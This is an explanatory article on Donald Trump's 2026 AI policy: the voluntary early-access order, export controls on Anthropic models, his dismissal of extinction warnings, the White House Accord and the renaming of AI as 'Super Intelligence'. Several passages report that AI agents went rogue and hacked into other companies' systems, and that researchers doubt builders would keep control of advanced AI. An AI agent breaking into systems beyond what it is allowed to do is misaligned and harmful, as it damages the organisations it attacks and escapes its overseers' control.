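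Reuters paraphrased this as a hope that technology bosses knew what they were doing, because he didn't. That is fair, though Trump's own words were vaguer. He was teasing rich men about their success at least as much as warning about machines, and he then signed a technology partnership with Britain. Still, it was an odd remark from a president who wanted to free the industry from regulation. Three months later, explaining why states should not regulate AI, he said that he hadn't needed a briefing and that "this is real easy business".

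He was more serious at the United Nations on 23 September, five days after Chequers. He said AI could be great but also dangerous, and proposed an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify that countries were complying. Biden had warned the same assembly a year earlier that AI might help people make such weapons. Trump's proposal fits badly with the idea of a race that can have only one winner, because it needs rivals, including China, to trust the system and give it access to useful information.

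Trump also expressed doubts about the financial returns at the March 2026 roundtable. He recalled asking how such enormous buildings would make a profit and being told the answer was "information". He told Sacks that "it better be true" because the country had "a big bet on it".

In May 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi in China the week before. "Yes. I did," he said, then immediately talked about how well the US was doing. He gave no details of the discussion.

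### Early access to new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about it. Officials then prepared an order that would give the government an early look at the most advanced models.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives watching, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he said at an unrelated event that day, recorded in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces New EPA Rules on Refrigerants* (2026). He said America was leading China, and he thought the order "could have been a blocker".

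Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied against the order. One objection may have been how long the government would have access. Newswav's *Trump signs executive order to give government early AI access*, citing The New York Times, reported that an earlier version gave the government exclusive use of new models for 90 days.

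He signed a version on 2 June with no ceremony. Companies could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change from his largely hands-off approach", but noted that the text disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the order also told agencies to speed up their use of AI in cyber defence and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled attacks.

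Trump's own explanation was about the version of the order he had refused to sign, while his staff made the case for the one he signed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed the order's aims as better cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. A White House post said "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation (quoted in O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026).

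Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". He was only partly right. Biden had required companies to report their test results, while Trump was asking them to voluntarily share the model itself, from which officials would learn more than from a company's account of its own tests.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the order "a step in the right direction". But he worried that the director of the National Security Agency had too much freedom to decide which models to examine, and that the government could "weaponize" this against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

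### The action against Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the administration used a different power to take much stronger action against Anthropic, which had just released a model called Fable 5 to the public. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days after the release, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. Officials spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls.

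These controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5. The company disabled both for all users (Reuters, *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*, 2026). The administration lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review of its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and the models returned the next day.

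Trump discussed the case on 18 June with Marc Caputo of Axios, in an interview that Senate Democrats (2026) transcribed. Asked whether Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a threat to national security, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had met Amodei at the G7 summit the day before and said Amodei seemed "like a nice guy, smart guy". He said Anthropic had responded quickly and responsibly, and added that people go to prison "for that", without specifying what he was referring to.

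He also said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in. He was probably referring to Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and makes its own AI models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Either way, the government acted partly on a warning from a company with a commercial stake in the outcome.

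Critics suspected that a grudge lay behind the restrictions. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, reported that the restrictions had surprised analysts and technology experts. Axios (2026) blamed both national security concerns and personality clashes, and noted that Anthropic was being treated in a way usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The officials' account of Jassy's warning gives them a specific safety reason for acting when they did, but it does not explain why the dispute needed such a sweeping measure or rule out that the earlier quarrel made them readier to use one.

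The June order is fairly easy to reconcile with Trump's opposition to regulation, because it is voluntary and he delayed it until he was satisfied that it would not slow companies down. The action against Anthropic is harder to reconcile, because it took two of America's most advanced models off the market for more than two weeks, the kind of delay he had warned against. It also came after the models were released, and there was no published standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand.

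It fits better with something he said when he signed the order on state laws. States Newsroom's *Trump signs order intended to block states from regulating AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI would not succeed without "one source of approval or disapproval". He was comfortable with the federal government having a say over AI companies, but objected to fifty state governments having one.

Caputo asked Trump whether he would shut Anthropic down. Trump said he didn't want to, because America was beating China. He said of AI that "the good far outweighs the bad," and promised to find the bad and stop it. Caputo then asked whether he would consider using the Defense Production Act to regulate or control AI. Trump said "I would," but that he wasn't sure he would have to. The act was the legal basis for the reporting rules he had revoked on his first day back in office.

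## Trump on extinction warnings and "Super Intelligence", from September 2026

In early September 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI was rapidly getting smarter in ways they did not fully understand. One of them put the chance that it would destroy humanity at more than 10 per cent, according to Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic safety researcher, said AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future. Both companies had also disclosed that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems.

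On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan to pace development and leave more time to manage the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it immediately.

### From Dallas to the United Nations

Trump gave his first answer around 10 September, before Amodei published the plan and at about the time Obama was telling Democrats that AI could be dangerous. Reporters on the tarmac in Dallas asked Trump whether he had any concerns that AI might wipe out humanity. "No, I don't have any," he said. According to *Trump on AI Extinction* (Abdullahi, 2026), his concern was that America would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win at AI. He thought the US was about a year ahead of China, which he said was "considered a lot".

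He was a little more accommodating on 13 September, while attending a golf tournament at his own course in Ireland. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he opposed a slowdown but was not against some guardrails. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he gave no details about the guardrails and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify.

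The next day he posted on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which America had "in spades". He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He also accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". According to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), it was the third day in a row that Trump had pushed back against calls for safety rules.

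The post is hard to reconcile with what he had said in Ireland a day earlier. Also, however intelligent he is, his term ends in January 2029, and if a clever president is the only safeguard, the country has to elect one every time.

Within days, Trump called for a new "AI Force". The name recalls the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. Walker reports that the idea set off a scramble to become his next AI adviser.

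He then raised AI at the United Nations on 22 September, in a 37-minute speech that also covered Iran and Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He said AI was "actually amazing, but we have to be careful", though he spent little time on caution. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* that news outlets transcribed the speech slightly differently, so these quotations may be off by a word or two.

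A year earlier, Trump had proposed to the same assembly using AI to police biological weapons. That is different from regulating AI companies, so he could consistently support one and reject the other. Still, by 2026 he said little in favor of international cooperation on AI.

### Why he thinks the warnings are wrong

Trump argued at the UN that people had raised false alarms before. He said "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying that AI would kill everyone and that robots would attack. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that he had made the same comparison the day before. He also likened the warnings to the "Russia, Russia, Russia hoax", his name for the allegations that his 2016 campaign had worked with Moscow.

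Most of this is wrong. Trump said the planet had been cooling, but it has been warming, and AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) noted that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are the cause. The 12-year figure probably goes back to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which said that emissions would have to fall steeply by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. It did not predict that everyone would be dead by then. The people Trump was answering were mostly AI researchers and the heads of AI companies, not climate campaigners, and he had some of them to lunch a week later.

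A better argument, close to the one he made, is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of the next prediction. But nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction, so we would see only failed ones even if the danger were real. Those failures also give no reason to dismiss the break-ins by AI agents, which had already happened.

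His second argument was about motives, and he named Amodei. A company can gain from alarming people about its own product, because the alarm makes the product sound powerful. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Telling investors that the product might kill them seems unlikely to raise the share price, though the warning may be there because lawyers like a prospectus to list every risk.

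Slowing down also costs money, and at least one company did slow down to some extent. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said on television the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

The people who played down the danger, including Jensen Huang, who sells the chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, had interests too. So did Trump. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). With this much money on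 every side, we can't tell who is right from their motives, so it makes more sense to listen to people with less to gain. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Days before the UN speech, he told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

Trump also argued that the government already had all the power it needed. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September. As proof, he said his administration had stopped "AI 'people'" such as Amodei from doing bad, or potentially bad, things. He presumably meant the June export controls on Anthropic. Those controls show that the government can pull a model, but in that case it acted only after the release.

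Criminal law has the same weakness. Prosecutors generally act after the harm, which would be no remedy for extinction, and they usually need to show that a person intended the harm. On 29 September a reporter asked Trump who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, a hard question for anyone who thinks existing law is enough. "It's not AI, it's SI," he replied, in the transcript published as Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). The reporter tried again, and Trump explained that SI stood for Super Intelligence.

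Trump's opening argument, about China, is the strongest of the four. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, America loses some of its lead, and the world may get the dangerous system anyway. Any plan for a slowdown, including Amodei's, has to deal with this.

"Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump wrote on 14 September. This assumes that the winner stays in control of the AI it builds, which the researchers doubt. If they are right, the first country to build it would also be the first to lose control of it. Trump never really answered this concern. He said the bad things wouldn't happen, and then argued about the race as if that were settled.

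His government did talk to China about the risks. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in the week of the UN speech, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. Trump sounded unenthusiastic about it on 29 September. He said he hadn't wanted to do anything "because we're leading", and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" The United States had reasons to act even while it was leading. A rogue agent can break into an American company's computers from anywhere. A country also usually gets better terms while it is ahead, and Trump himself estimated the lead at about a year.

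### The White House Accord

On the morning of 29 September, Trump repeated that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He was speaking at the launch of America.gov, a website where the public can ask a chatbot about government services. He said the site could not "in theory, be hacked into", but gave no evidence.

Then Trump had lunch at the White House with AI executives. Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left, and Amodei and Brockman were also there. Afterwards Trump led executives out to the driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. They had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Basu lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

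The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out:

- The company hires an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its systems for controlling and monitoring AI are working as intended.
- An independent committee of its board of directors oversees this work and receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams.
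- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as they should, both in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team makes sure that all of these controls are operating.

A reporter asked whether the accord was binding in any way. "I think it's morally binding, yeah," Trump said. He also called it "almost like a constitution, in a way", because he and "the biggest people in the world" had signed it, and described it as "a form of protection".

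It is strange to compare the accord to a constitution, because no court can enforce it. It does improve on the promises Biden obtained in 2023, which didn't specify who would audit the companies. But the auditors check that a company's controls work as the company intends, so a firm with weak controls that ran as designed could presumably pass. The auditors then report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires them to tell the government or the public what they find.

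The same day, while Altman was speaking at an OpenAI event, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started to break into other organisations' systems. Trump, meanwhile, praised "tremendous self-policing" and said the companies understood they had to do it. He now had a page of signatures to support the hope he had expressed to Huang at Chequers, but he was still relying on the companies to police themselves.

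The accord doesn't clearly break Trump's promise not to "rein it in", since the companies are restraining themselves, but it is harder to reconcile with his view of the danger. A week after comparing the warnings to a hoax, he put his name to a document about AI hacking and biological and chemical threats, and called it protection. He may have changed his mind a little. He may also have wanted something to show voters before the midterm elections on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. Walker reports that advisers had warned Trump that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans.

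Trump also said the executives had agreed to win over local opponents of data centres by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular", and said that if they didn't, companies would have to build overseas.

Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei's reading is consistent with the text, which vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations". Trump said he would soon name a new official to lead AI policy and was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, though he didn't suggest who would be on it. His interest in a board suggests he doesn't really think he is the only guardrail.

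Another reporter asked Trump what a bad actor could do with the technology, based on what his intelligence officials had told him. Trump first talked about what a good actor could do, saying AI was finding medical solutions that people "never thought even possible".

### From AI to SI

Trump's renaming of AI began in mid-September, amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, when he polled his Truth Social followers several times on what its new name should be. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of these polls, according to Walker, but Trump chose a different name.

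At the UN, Trump said that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake and it is not fake". He said that from then on all United States documents, "and hopefully the world's", would instead use "super", which he called "much more accurate". He was objecting to "artificial" in the sense of fake, as in artificial flowers. The word can also describe something real that people have made, such as artificial light, and the scientists who named the field in the 1950s used it in that sense.

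Trump signed the executive order on 29 September, a few hours after launching the website. The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also called on Congress to write the new name into law. On the driveway he told reporters that "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people anywhere in the world at this" had changed the name, and that Xi had agreed they were the smartest people in the world at what they do.

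Researchers already used "superintelligence" in the technical sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised, for a machine that could outwit everybody and may not exist yet. Many of the extinction warnings are about such a machine. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" also covers a chatbot that explains passport forms. Officials who want to write about the dangers of superintelligence now need another term for it, and readers who see "Super Intelligence" in a government report can't tell from the name whether it means a spam filter or the kind of machine Bostrom described. Axios asked the White House whether Trump had meant to invoke the existing concept, and got no immediate reply.

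He probably hadn't. His stated reasons were all about how the word "artificial" sounds, and he used "Super Intelligence" for products already on sale. Some businessmen liked the new term for much the same reason. Jeff Bezos told Fox News that "artificial" was "not a very flattering thing", and Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI.

On 6 October the Justice Department told its staff to use the new term, "Super Intelligence", including in court filings "when appropriate". Two days later Trump wrote in a post that the White House "considers anyone that uses the term, 'Artificial Intelligence,'" instead of the "highly accepted new and more accurate term, 'Super Intelligence,' THE ENEMY!" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*).

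Trump may well have been joking. The post didn't say what would happen to people or firms that kept using the old name, and his order binds only federal agencies. Around the same time, an Axios journalist who had found pages still using "artificial intelligence" was asking the White House for comment, so some of those using the old name may have been government employees. But he didn't label the post as a joke, and not everyone reported it as one. A week later, *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, presented it as the White House's actual view.

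RT reported a newer remark, in which Trump said that the technology was super and not artificial, that it could sometimes become too super, and that people needed to watch for this. RT gave his words in Russian, so the original English may have differed somewhat. The business daily Kommersant also reported, in *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026), that he had acknowledged that AI's development needed watching.

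This is the closest he came that autumn to talking about superintelligence as researchers use the term, meaning AI that might become too capable for people to handle. He seems to have reached the idea by playing on his own brand name, and he didn't say who should do the watching or what they should do if it happened. Even so, five weeks earlier in Dallas he had said he had no concerns of this kind.
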